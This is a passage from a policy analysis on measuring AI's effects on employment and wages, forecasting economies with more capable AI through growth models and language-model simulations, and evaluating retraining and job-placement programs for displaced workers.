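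Denmark had the same decline in early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in the United States. Humlum and Vestergaard could also see which Danish employers were using AI, and they found that workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut their young staff more than others had. If AI was replacing junior employees, those workplaces should have made larger cuts.

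This comparison is imperfect. About 40% of workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had used them at work anyway, so the "non-adopters" were using AI too, which would make any effect look smaller. An employer might also stop hiring graduates before adopting AI because it expects to automate their work later. And the records end in December 2024, so the study doesn't cover later tools. It is still better evidence about cause than any exposure score because it measures adoption directly.

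### National surveys and wages

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, has found no clear effect of AI on the US workforce as a whole. Its first report, in October 2025, found that the mix of occupations was changing a little faster than in the past, but that the change had begun before AI came into wide use. beSpacific's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* reproduces the report's main points. In a 2026 update, the lab compared the shift with those that followed computers in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s. The shift was somewhat sharper in the early months after AI's launch, but the overall pattern was similar, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*. The lab's analysis of October 14, 2026 again found no clear link between AI and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on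 Research Jobs Remain Unclear*.

This can be reconciled with the ADP results. If young people in exposed occupations made up 3% of all workers, a 19% shortfall among them would be less than 0.6% of total employment. A shortfall that small could easily go undetected in a national average, especially if some of the people affected had found other work.

The payroll findings are harder to reconcile with a study of new graduates, the group that should be suffering most. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the Current Population Survey for June, July and August 2026 and found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment relative to older graduates or to young workers without a college degree. Including people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the graduates' rate, but this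 broader rate wasn't significantly higher than in earlier summers either.

Unemployment is a narrow measure, though. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a café counts as employed, and one who has gone back to university may not count as looking for work. The survey also includes few recent graduates, so a moderate effect might not show up. It is still evidence against a large increase in graduates with no work at all.

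The findings on wages conflict more directly. Edlich and Slok compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and estimated that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower in those where people used Claude most. They found no effect on employment. They reported a decline of 24.3% for service workers and no significant change for top earners. By their estimate, 5.8 million workers were losing a total of $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each.

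Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost the opposite, that employers adjusted the number of young workers but not base pay, and the Danish records show no loss of earnings for people who use chatbots. Edlich and Slok's wage result deserves less confidence than these two findings. Pay for low earners rose unusually fast after the pandemic and then slowed, so someone comparing pay before and after 2023 could mistake that slowdown for an effect of AI. Edlich and Slok also assign one usage score to a whole occupation, whereas the Danish researchers knew which individuals used the tools. They work at Apollo, an investment firm with no obvious stake in the dispute, but their result needs to be replicated with individual pay records before anyone bases policy on it.

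### The 1.5 million missing jobs

The largest number in the debate, 1.5 million "missing" white-collar jobs, comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report that the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, published with RAISE US. The United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that there would have been about 33.4 million if they had kept growing along their 2005–2019 path. The difference is about 4.5% of the expected total.

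Roughly 700,000 of these jobs existed in April 2023 and have since disappeared. The others were never created, but would have been if the trend had continued. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period. The report attributes the shortfall to a lack of hiring, which fits the ADP results. It also found that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while across the broader economy it had barely changed. If entry-level jobs normally made up 20% of postings, a 5% decline would reduce their share to 19%.

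The 1.5 million figure depends heavily on the trend line. If white-collar employment had been expected to grow half a percentage point more slowly each year after 2019, perhaps because more baby boomers were retiring, the expected total would be about 1.1 million lower and most of the shortfall would disappear. The job-posting figures have a similar problem because their average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of that boom may explain part of the gap.

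RAISE US, which the OpenAI Foundation backs, also has a stake in the subject, since it raises money to help workers through AI disruption. At its launch, its chief executive, Gina Raimondo, warned of unemployment that "could destabilize our country and our democracy" (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*, Associated Press). That stake doesn't make the arithmetic wrong, but the figure is best read as a measure of something unexplained, not as a count of jobs that AI has taken.

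### Interest rates, overhiring and trade

The rival explanations are hard to dismiss because the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. High rates are especially hard on software companies and startups, which spend money years before they earn it back, and these companies employ many people in occupations exposed to AI. If rates were the cause, equally exposed jobs should have held up in industries that borrow little, such as universities. Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for exposure to rate increases, and the gap remained. It also continued to widen after the Fed cut rates several times in 2024 and 2025, though hiring can take a long time to respond.

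The second possibility is that technology companies overhired. They recruited very quickly in 2021 and 2022, and many later decided they had too many people. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, gives this as one reason for the layoffs that people blame on AI. Records of each firm's headcount since 2019 would help test this explanation, because the firms that grew most during the boom should have made the biggest cuts later. The ADP gap persists without technology firms, which counts against overhiring as a full explanation. A correction should also end once firms return to their normal size, so each further year of decline makes overhiring a less plausible cause.

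Trade could bias the comparison in either direction. Tariffs mainly affect manufacturers and other goods businesses, whose workers tend to have low exposure to AI, so they would probably hurt the comparison group and make AI look less harmful than it is. Moving office work abroad would instead hurt the exposed group and make AI look more harmful, because jobs that people can do from home can often be done from another country. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence of higher graduate unemployment in 2026 in occupations suited to remote work, although the ADP gap remains after controlling for whether a job can be done remotely. Multinationals' headcounts by country and occupation would show whether the missing junior jobs had moved abroad or disappeared.

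Education also complicates the comparison, because exposed occupations employ more graduates. Anything that hurts young graduates in general can therefore look like an effect of AI. The ADP gap narrows after controlling for education, which suggests that such factors explain part of it.

The most useful new data would record when each employer adopted AI, for what purpose, and whom it hired before and afterwards. Interest rates and overhiring affect adopters and non-adopters alike, so a difference between otherwise similar firms would be good evidence that AI was responsible. The US Census Bureau already asks businesses whether they use AI, and states collect quarterly wage records for unemployment insurance. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Monroe, 2026) maps the federal sources researchers could use. An American version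 of the Danish study, with new surveys every year, would be a good use of the Foundation's money.

### The case that fears of mass job loss are overblown

People who think fears about AI and jobs are exaggerated can point to the national totals. Almost four years after ChatGPT appeared, American employers added 165,000 jobs in a single month. In *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, a regular review of the data, the economist Berger (2026) saw mounting evidence in September that the labor market was regaining momentum. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years (cited in Humlum and Vestergaard). Nothing on that scale had happened by late 2026, although his longest deadline runs to 2030.

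The sceptics can accept that AI is useful and that people have adopted it. In Denmark, most employers in exposed occupations had adopted chatbots, and many workers said the tools saved them time, yet employment and pay did not change. That is roughly what the elasticity example predicts when demand grows along with productivity, or when people use the saved time for work that previously went undone. Earlier office technologies also changed most people's tasks long before they changed the number of people employed.

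The bad news may also have causes other than AI. New graduates' unemployment reached 5.6% in early 2026, according to SIEPR, but interest rates and earlier overhiring would have hurt graduates even without AI. Young people's jobs have declined at Danish workplaces whether or not their employers encourage chatbot use, and part of the American gap predates the technology. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* concludes that the evidence is inconclusive and that claims of harm to particular groups are premature. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. If he is right, employers won't save enough labor to cause mass unemployment.

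This case is convincing for the period up to 2026. No study described here found mass job loss, and several could have detected it. The case is weaker for young workers, because inconclusive results do not rule out real harm, and a slow fall in hiring would hurt them without causing a spike in layoffs. It is weakest as a guide to the future. The best evidence of no effect concerns the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, and employers may respond quite differently to systems that can finish a whole project alone. The lack of mass layoffs is a reason to doubt that the crisis has already arrived, but it is a much weaker reason to stop measuring AI's effects on jobs and incomes.

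### How a measurement grant could fail

The most likely failure is that good data arrives too late. The March 2026 version of the Danish study still describes the labor market of December 2024, and its data on firms' finances stops in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. Even with some of the best records in the world, the study could not show whether employers were keeping AI's gains as profit. A new survey that takes a year to design and another to run would report on tools that most employers had already replaced. A widening gap between the last month of data and the publication date would be the sign of this problem.

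Getting employment data quickly usually means relying on a private company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'It's not going away'*, describes a live dashboard of entry-level employment that Brynjolfsson is building with ADP, which should show changes well before most academic papers could. But ADP owns the records and could withdraw access, and researchers without an agreement can't check the results or find out why its sample shows a larger gap than national surveys do. A grant that pays economists' salaries without securing access to the records may produce another paper on exposure scores, which can be built from the public O*NET database.

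Researchers also depend on AI companies for usage logs, which is more awkward because the companies have an interest in what the logs show. According to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds*, the Yale researchers want privacy-protected data from all the leading providers, including data on use by businesses and through APIs, which let other software call an AI model directly. Business and API use matters most for jobs. A program that processes invoices overnight may replace more clerical work than thousands of chats, but it would not appear in a sample of chatbot conversations.

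The Foundation is unusually well placed to help with this because it controls OpenAI, one of the companies that hold the logs. OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange already gives selected researchers some access, subject to the company's review. The Foundation could ask for more, such as regular public releases by occupation and country, and could pay an outside body to combine them with other companies' data under common definitions. It should also insist that researchers can publish without a company's approval. Outsiders will have little reason to trust the measurements the Foundation paid for if the main results come from OpenAI's logs alone, or if researchers must wait months for clearance to publish an unwelcome finding.

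## Forecasting an economy with far more capable AI

Better statistics would show what AI has done so far, but they may be a poor guide to an economy in which AI does most valuable work. Past machines took over some tasks and left others that only people could do. When cash machines began handing out money, bank staff spent more of their time selling and advising. If AI could sell and advise too, the bank would have no reason to move its staff to that work. Two centuries of data on automation include no case in which machines could also do the work left to people, so extending past trends means assuming that AI won't be able to do it either.

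New policies also make forecasting harder. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people change their behavior when the rules change, so a pattern measured under one policy may not hold under another. Records of how people look for work when benefits last six months are a poor guide to what they would do if they received a permanent dividend.

Siddarth and Zaremba therefore want the Foundation to pay for "multi-agent economic simulations", in which AI programs act as the households, firms and governments of a model economy. These are the "world-simulators" planned for the Econ Lab. They would accompany scenario planning, in which experts assume several possible futures and work out how to respond to each. For example, OpenAI says the commission that the American Enterprise Institute runs with the Urban Institute will write low-, moderate- and high-disruption scenarios and link signs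 of disruption to response plans.

### What drives wages in models of automation

The simplest tool is a growth model, a few equations that connect machines, workers and output. A common version is Y = Z × K^α × L^(1−α), where Y is output, K is machines and other capital, L is labor and Z is productivity. If firms compete, workers receive a share 1−α of all income. With α at 0.4, doubling capital raises both output and wages by 32%. Wages rise because production still requires workers, and each worker now has more equipment.

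Wages can fall if machines become perfect substitutes for people. If a firm can rent a system that does a bookkeeper's whole job for $8,000 a year, no bookkeeper can earn much more than that, and pay will drop further as the systems get cheaper. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes such a scenario, in which wages collapse while the economy grows 18% a year. Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) also ties wages to the cost of the computing power that could replace a person. Wages need not collapse in his model, because that cost could stay high if computing power were scarce. But labor's share of income shrinks toward zero as computing power grows.

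Daron Acemoglu forecasts tiny productivity gains because he starts from a different assumption, that AI will reliably do few valuable tasks over the next decade. He multiplies the share of the economy that AI affects by the average cost saving. If AI cut costs by 14% in tasks that made up 5% of the economy, productivity would rise by 0.7% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. The gain would be ten times larger if AI cut costs by the same amount across half the economy.

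In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use the pace of AI as an input to their model. In the model, AI takes over a growing share of cognitive work, and displaced workers have to look for jobs in other occupations. The table combines their results with the GDP figures from Brown's (2026) *How AI might reshape the economy*.

| Scenario | US GDP in January 2030 | Compared with no AI | Other effects by 2030 |
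|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $33.6 trillion | | |
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | 2% higher | Unemployment up 0.1 percentage points |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | 8% higher | Cognitive employment down 4% |
| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | 32% higher | Growth of 15% a year; labor share down from 60% to 45%; almost one in five cognitive workers unemployed |

In the extreme scenario, workers as a group would earn 45% of $44.4 trillion, or about $20 trillion. That is roughly what they would earn without AI, when they would receive 60% of a $33.6 trillion economy. Owners of capital would therefore receive nearly all of the extra $11 trillion. The model comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of an AI company that may have an interest in making AI sound powerful. But it is useful because readers who doubt the extreme scenario can enter a slower pace of AI and see how the results change.

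### What economists and forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and the public. The median forecast in every group was annual growth of 2.5%, a little above the usual official forecasts of about 2%.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* also covers a rapid scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this a 14% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same name. If it happened, they expected growth of 3.5% and a fall in labor force participation, the share of adults working or looking for work, from 62% to 55% by 2050. AI would account for about half of that fall, or roughly 10 million jobs.

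The answers vary widely around these medians. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* reports that the middle 80% of answers for labor force participation in the rapid scenario ranged from 45.5% to 61%. At today's population, the difference between those two rates is more than 40 million people.

Growth of 3.5% is also far below the 15% in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, even though Karger and colleagues describe more capable AI. Part of the reason is that Karger and colleagues specified what AI could do and left respondents to judge how quickly firms would adopt it, whereas Korinek and colleagues assume that AI is already doing almost half of today's cognitive work.

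Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with US workers, who seem to differ mostly over AI's abilities. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least four-fifths of their current work, while only 5% of US workers thought so about their own jobs. Both groups saw a similar link between automation of their own jobs and unemployment. Together, the findings suggest that better forecasts of AI's capabilities alone wouldn't settle the dispute among economists, who differ mostly over its effects.

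Karger and colleagues published their results in March 2026, before most of that year's advances in AI, so economists might now give the rapid scenario more than a 14% chance. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reported that hundreds of economists called for immediate action in July. But opinion may not have shifted far. In October, EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) described a newer Forecasting Research Institute survey in which about 80% of each group expected the end of 2030 to look much like 2026.

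### Building a simulated economy

A simulation of many separate households and firms can show who loses as well as how much the economy as a whole changes. *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) presents one for the United States. Its agents are households, firms, a bank and a government. A neural network sets how much each household spends and works. It was trained on surveys from 2014 to 2018, including about 32,000 pairs of interviews that show how a household's spending changed from one interview to the next.

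The next step was to give the agents budgets, so that no money appears from nowhere. A household that earns $60,000, pays $10,000 in tax and spends $45,000 has $5,000 to add to its savings. A government that starts the year owing $100 billion at 3% interest, spends $30 billion and collects $28 billion in tax must owe $105 billion at the end of the year.

Rules then turn everyone's choices into next year's economy. Output follows the growth equation above, wages adjust until firms want as much labor as households offer, and investment adds to the stock of machines. Mi and colleagues didn't know some of the values in these rules, such as how much people prefer spending now to spending later, so they tried 512 combinations and kept the one that best reproduced the economy from 2015 to 2019. That combination reduced the error by 45% on the runs used for the search but by only 17% for 2020 to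 2025, so some of the improvement did not carry over to new years.

To test a policy, the researchers simulated the economy twice from the same starting point with the same random events, changing only the policy. In one experiment, the government cut taxes and borrowed heavily until its debt reached 180% of GDP in 2018, then brought it down to 121% by 2024. In the comparison run, debt rose to 121% without the early surge. They repeated each version five times because the result of a single run might be due to chance.

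The last step was to compare the simulation with real data. The simulated spread of household spending overlapped with the real one by 94.9%. A high overlap was to be expected, because each prediction starts from what the household actually spent earlier, and most households' spending doesn't change much. The network predicted changes in a household's spending only about 12% better than guessing the average change would have. The simulation also underestimated joblessness, which is a serious flaw in a tool that might one day forecast mass unemployment. About 24% of people in the test data worked no hours, but only 7% did in the simulation.

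One-year forecasts of output, consumption and capital for 2024 came within 0.8% of the real figures. But the economy had grown at nearly the same rate the year before, so assuming the same growth again would also have worked well. The simulation completely missed the 2020 slump. When Mi and colleagues imposed an 8% cut in working hours for that year, simulated output fell by 3.3% and then grew by 5.2% in 2021, close to the actual 6.1%. The simulation could trace the effects of a shock once someone had supplied it, so to use it for AI, researchers would have to decide how much work AI takes over and when.

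### Language models as households

Mi and colleagues' households can only repeat kinds of behavior found in the surveys. *AgentEconomist* (2026) argues for using language models instead, because they can reason about untried policies, such as a universal basic income. In *SimCity* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), language models controlled up to 1,000 households, the firms, the government and the central bank. Each simulated month, every household received a report on its finances and the city's prices, then decided what to buy, whether to take a job and where to live.

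Feng and colleagues' simulated city reproduced several textbook patterns, such as richer households spending a smaller share of their income on food. But language models are trained on textbooks, so the model may have repeated these patterns rather than generated them. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) warns that such simulations can replay events from the training text.

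Some results also follow almost directly from the assumptions. When Feng and colleagues changed firms' requirements so that computing skills replaced physical labor, people with computing skills pulled ahead of everyone else. The size of the gap could have been informative, but Feng and colleagues didn't calibrate the city to real data and say it is not a prediction of reality.

*HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) is a better test. It gave 13 language models the histories of real American households and asked what each household did next, including after stimulus payments and job losses. On questions with numerical answers, the best language model's errors were 12% smaller than those of a forecast that nothing would change. The errors of a conventional statistical model trained separately for each question were 19% smaller. The language models did no worse on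 data released after their training ended, which is fairly good evidence that they weren't just remembering the answers.

The models' mistakes would still matter in a simulation. The median household said it would spend or donate 5% of a permanent 10% raise, while three leading models predicted 30% to 40%. Households may underestimate their own spending, but a government that relied on the models could expect far too large a boost from a tax cut. The same three models predicted that 94% to 100% of unemployed people would still be unemployed a month later, but only half were. If 94% of those still unemployed remained so each month, 69% of the original group would be unemployed after six months, compared with fewer than 2% if half did.

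Language models may also simulate people who are too alike, a problem that *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) identifies. Suppose half of all households could live on their savings for a year and the other half for a week. A simulation that gave every household six months of savings would get the average about right but miss nearly all the hardship that a month without pay would cause.

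Researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore are trying to keep these differences by using real spending records. *NTU team's AI tool among 14 projects worldwide funded by OpenAI* (Koh, 2026) describes a system that turns data from 1.5 million South Koreans into anonymous profiles, which AI agents use to predict how households would respond to a policy. The data come from a budgeting app and cover spending and income from 2023 to 2025. OpenAI the company, not the Foundation, is providing $100,000, half of it in credits for OpenAI's models.

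The team will compare its predictions with what people did when South Korea gave out cash in July and September 2025, which they had to spend at eligible shops by November. If someone spent a $100 handout on groceries and saved $60 they would otherwise have spent on food, the policy created only $40 of new spending. Records from before and after the handouts can help separate new spending from spending that would have happened anyway, which makes this a much stronger test than matching a textbook curve. However, people who use a budgeting app may be unusually careful with money, and a language model trained after 2025 may have read how the handouts turned out. Accurate predictions would also be weak evidence of how people would behave if they lost their jobs permanently.

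### What rough models can still rule out

No country has been through the change that the Foundation wants to simulate, so even a model that passes every test on past data could fail. In Mi and colleagues' borrowing experiment, output rose by 0.1%, but in a standard economic model with the same debt path, it fell by 0.5%. They acknowledge that the data can't show which result is right, because the United States never followed that path. If two models predict opposite effects from an ordinary tax cut, a precise forecast for an economy run mostly by AI doesn't deserve much trust.

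Defenders of simulation reply that a model can be useful without predicting the future, because it can expose policies that fail in every scenario. Suppose a government planned to support people who lose their jobs, but needed nine months to approve each claim. Many would run out of money before they were approved, whether AI displaced 100,000 people or 10 million. Other policies fail only in some scenarios. A 1% tax on wages would raise about $200 billion a year in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, about the same as without AI, but far more people would need help. Even without knowing which scenario will occur, officials could learn from this that a program funded by the tax needs another source of money in reserve.

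This is a good argument for modeling but a weaker one for elaborate simulations, because both problems would show up in a spreadsheet. AI agents are worth the extra cost when the result depends on how people react, such as whether they would work less if they received a dividend. The models also need to differ in their assumptions. In the growth equation that Mi and colleagues use, competitive firms always pay workers the same share of income, so a hundred runs could all indicate that a wage tax is safe only because none of them allows labor's share to fall.

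The Foundation could test how far to trust these tools by having researchers publish predictions before a policy starts, for example before RAISE US begins its wage insurance trials. The researchers could use a simulation and a simple statistical model to forecast how many people will claim the insurance, how soon they will find work and at what pay, then compare both sets of forecasts with the results. If the simulation were no more accurate than the simple model for a trial in one state, it would be a poor basis for redesigning a national tax system.

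## Retraining and job placement for displaced workers

Siddarth and Zaremba called the evidence on retraining mixed. Gina Raimondo of RAISE US went further, calling past efforts "ineffective", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Her description is roughly fair for ordinary courses funded by the US government, which have not clearly raised earnings. It is unfair to job-search assistance, which is cheap and did well in a large trial, and to courses that employers in one industry help design.

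### The federal trial of job-search help and training

From November 2011 to April 2013, the research firm Mathematica randomly assigned more than 34,000 job seekers in 28 parts of the United States to three levels of help at government job centers. One group could use only basic services, mostly self-service tools for finding and applying for jobs. Another could also get staff help, such as one-on-one advice and skills assessments. The third could get all of these services and apply for a government-funded course. The limits on what each group could use lasted 15 months.

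Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* found that people who got staff help earned more than those who got only basic services. The gain was $7,100 per person over 30 months in surveys, or $3,300 over 36 months in a government earnings database. Even the smaller gain was almost four times the total extra cost of about $850 per person. Most of that cost was for courses, which participants or other programs paid for, and only $114 was for advice, workshops and similar services.

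The size of the gain is a little hard to believe. People offered staff help received, on average, only 27 more minutes of one-on-one advice than people with basic services, and their household incomes were no higher near the end of the study. But earlier research also found that job-search help gets people back to work sooner, so there probably was some gain.

Adding government-funded training produced no detectable gain in earnings or employment over 30 months. It raised the share of people who completed a course from 30% to 39%, but only 41% of those who trained for a specific occupation found a job in it. Courses cost about $3,200 per person across the whole group, or about $6,400 for each person who enrolled.

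This doesn't prove that training fails, because many people who couldn't get government funding found a course anyway. Half of the group offered funding enrolled in training, compared with 41% of the group offered only staff help. If a course raised someone's earnings by $2,000 a year, a nine-point difference in enrollment would raise the group's average by $180, which the trial could easily have missed. Fortson, Rotz and colleagues (2017), who wrote the report, add that the results might have differed in a stronger economy or with more funding. Unemployment was about 8% in 2012, and the programs' budget was the smallest in more than a decade.

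### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Trade Adjustment Assistance was a much more generous federal program for people who lost their jobs to imports or offshoring. On average, it provided $10,000 a year for two years of training and $15,000 a year in extended unemployment benefits during the training, or about $50,000 for someone who used both for two years.

Investigators at the Department of Labor decided which groups of laid-off workers qualified for the program, and some were more lenient than others. Because cases were assigned to investigators almost at random, *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) could compare similar workers whose investigators were more or less lenient, using data on about 300,000 people. Workers who took up the program gave up about $10,000 in income while training, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who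 did not retrain. A third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more.

By the tenth year, the two groups' annual earnings were the same again. Hyman thinks the new skills had gone out of date. Part of the evidence is that the gains faded only in states where training was short. The total gain was close to the cost of the program, and Hyman estimates an annual return between 0% and 9.1%. The estimate is probably low, because some workers who qualified never used the benefits.

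*AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining* (Jacobs 2025) describes an earlier, much more negative study, which found that participants still earned slightly less than similar displaced workers outside the program four years after losing their jobs. But participants could spend two or three years in training, and many finished during a deep recession, so four years may have been too soon to judge. Hyman's method also deals better with differences between workers that researchers can't observe. However, Hyman's study is evidence for training combined with two years of income support, and few programs offer both.

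### Training for one industry

Sectoral programs train people for jobs in a particular local industry, and employers help decide what to teach. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews four randomized evaluations of eight programs, with 6,465 participants in all. Per Scholas, in New York, taught information technology for 15 weeks. Year Up gave young adults six months of classes and a six-month internship, often at a large company. Project QUEST, in San Antonio, supported people through one to three years of community college, mainly for jobs in health care.

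In the year after training, applicants offered a place earned 14% to 38% more than applicants who lost the lottery. Three of the evaluations followed people for at least five years, and the gains were still 12% to 34% in the latest year measured. For Project QUEST, the latest year was eleven years after people applied.

The results were less consistent across providers. The WorkAdvance trial tested the same model at Per Scholas and three other organizations. *Long-Term Effects of a Sectoral Advancement Strategy* (Schaberg and Greenberg, 2020) reports that people offered a place at Per Scholas earned $38,404 in 2018, five to seven years after enrolling, $6,281 more than the control group. At the other three, the gains ranged from $787 to $2,849 and could have been due to chance. Per Scholas had run this kind of program for years, while two of the others had essentially built theirs for the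 trial. A funder that pays new organizations to copy Per Scholas should expect smaller gains, at least at first.

WorkAdvance cost roughly $5,000 to $7,000 per participant. Year Up cost about $28,000, but the employers who hosted its interns paid more than half. Schaberg and Greenberg found that the benefits of WorkAdvance exceeded its costs at all four providers, including those whose earnings gains were uncertain.

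| Program | How researchers tested it | Effect on earnings | Approximate cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff help at job centers | Randomized trial | $3,300 over 36 months to $7,100 over 30 months | $850 more than basic services |
| Government-funded courses | Same trial | No detectable gain over 30 months | $6,400 per person who enrolled |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | Near-random assignment of investigators | $50,000 over ten years, with no annual gain by the end | $50,000, including benefits |
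| WorkAdvance | Randomized trial | 14% in the second year; $2,716 in 2018 | $5,000 to $7,000 |
| Year Up | Randomized trial | 39% in the second year; 34% in the fifth | $28,000 |

### Why sectoral programs do better

Sectoral programs choose their applicants carefully. WorkAdvance providers required anything from sixth-grade reading and math to a high school diploma, and had behavioral requirements such as passing a drug test. The screening can't explain the gains, because it came before the lottery, so the control group had passed it too. But it limits whom the results apply to, since the courses may not work for people who wouldn't turn up to several interviews on time.

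Working with employers seems to matter more. WorkAdvance more than doubled the share of people working in the industries it trained them for, and its participants earned more mainly because they got better-paid jobs. They were no more likely than the control group to be working in 2017 or 2018. Katz and colleagues found signs that results improved at two of the providers after staff switched from placing people in jobs quickly to training them first, which suggests that the courses helped.

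Recognized credentials probably also helped. Employers are often reluctant to pay for skills that a worker could take to a rival, and a certificate lets someone without a degree prove those skills. In the WorkAdvance trial, 54% of people offered a place at Per Scholas earned a credential relevant to the industry, compared with 8% of the control group. In the federal trial, the figures for any training credential were 29% and 24%. Sectoral programs may therefore seem more effective partly because they were tested more fairly, with a large difference in training between the two groups.

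The programs also help people finish their training, with career coaching and other support during the course and often after they start work. In the federal trial, about one in five trainees dropped out, and only about 20% of people offered the full range of services got any program help with costs such as childcare or transportation. But the sectoral trials tested whole packages, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the support, or how much would be lost if a funder cut the coaching to save money.

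### Retraining workers exposed to AI

Axios reported that a study of 23 million participants in federal workforce programs, *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026), found that retraining rarely moved people into jobs less exposed to automation. But only about 5% of the records are for people who received any training, so the study is weaker evidence against retraining than Axios's description suggests. Most of the others received lighter help, such as career counseling or job matching, which isn't meant to prepare anyone for a new occupation.

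Where the records were complete enough, 45% of people returned to the same industry and 27% to the same occupation. About 39% of people who received training moved to jobs with less routine mental work, compared with about 22% of those who didn't. Jacobs and Canedy consider this a small improvement and don't claim that the courses caused it. It could also reflect who signs up for training. Only about 1% of the sample has records of occupations both before and after the program.

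They also measured how routine a job was, not whether AI could do it. A cashier who became a paralegal would count as a success, although AI may be better at a paralegal's work than a cashier's. The most common job after training was driving heavy trucks, held by 16% of trainees, which looks like a safe choice only if driverless trucks spread slowly.

*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) measured exposure to AI directly and reached much more optimistic conclusions. It compared people who took federally funded training with similar people who received only job-search help. For workers from highly exposed occupations, training was worth about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 in 2022–2024. Most of the gain came from moving into less exposed occupations. An August 2025 version of the study also found that exposed workers who trained for AI-intensive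 jobs gained 29% less than those who trained for other work, which is a reason to be careful about paying for courses in AI skills.

The $3,000 figure is probably too high. It amounts to $12,000 a year, nearly twice the gain at Per Scholas, even though the federal system's courses showed no gain in a randomized trial. In the August 2025 version, Hyman and colleagues included only people who had earnings in each of the three quarters after the program, which leaves out trainees who failed to find steady work. Unusually strong demand for workers in the early 2020s may also have raised the estimate. The finding that people did better by moving away from work exposed to AI is more useful than the dollar amount, although it too needs a randomized test.

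### A funder's choices

The OpenAI Foundation would first have to decide whom to enroll. The sectoral trials mostly served low-income adults without degrees, who had a lot to gain from a job paying $38,000. An accountant who used to earn $80,000 might complete the same course and still lose more than half their income. *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, a 2005 article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, says that most of displaced workers' losses come from lower pay in their next jobs and that government programs are too small to make up much of the difference. Jacobs and Canedy's measure, which combines pay and routine work, improved for 65% of participants in their early twenties but only 47% of those in their early sixties. For many older workers, wage insurance may be more useful than a course.

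Choosing which occupations to train people for is harder because AI keeps changing. Jack Malde, a workforce policy researcher, told The New York Times, "What we think is resilient now might not be resilient later." Per Scholas and Year Up did well partly by training people for entry-level technology and office jobs, some of which AI may now be able to do. Short courses waste less money if an occupation shrinks, but in Hyman's study of trade-displaced workers, the benefits that faded were those of short training. One compromise is a short course that leads to a job, followed by money for further training a year or two later. The funder could also require providers to close a course when local employers stop hiring its graduates.

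Paid work experience lets people earn money while they learn, and it requires an employer who wants the trainee. In Jacobs and Canedy's data, 71% of registered apprentices had better outcomes after the program, compared with 58% of people without training. But employers choose their apprentices, which may explain some of the difference, and apprentices' pay improved no more on average than that of people without training. A funder could test whether paid work experience helps by randomly selecting participants from applicants whom an employer had already accepted.

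AI career guidance is attractive because people with federal training vouchers face more than 75,000 programs, with no comparable data on how well each one works. RAISE US plans to test AI career coaching, and Siddarth and Zaremba want AI to help people make career decisions. An AI adviser would not save much money, because the extra staff services in the federal trial cost only $114 per person. To be worthwhile, it would need to give better advice or reach people who never visit a job center. The evidence for human advisers is stronger for now, so the sensible test is to randomly assign job seekers to a human adviser, an AI adviser or both, and compare their later earnings. The test should also check whether the AI sends too many people toward the same few occupations.

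### Judging whether a program worked

Completion and job placement rates are easy to collect but can be badly misleading. In 2018, 83% of people offered a place at Per Scholas worked during the year, but so did 85% of the control group. The program did raise the pay of those offered a place, which only the comparison revealed. A provider can also raise its placement rate by picking people who would have found work anyway. A randomized control group chosen from the same applicants would make this visible, because its members would do just as well.

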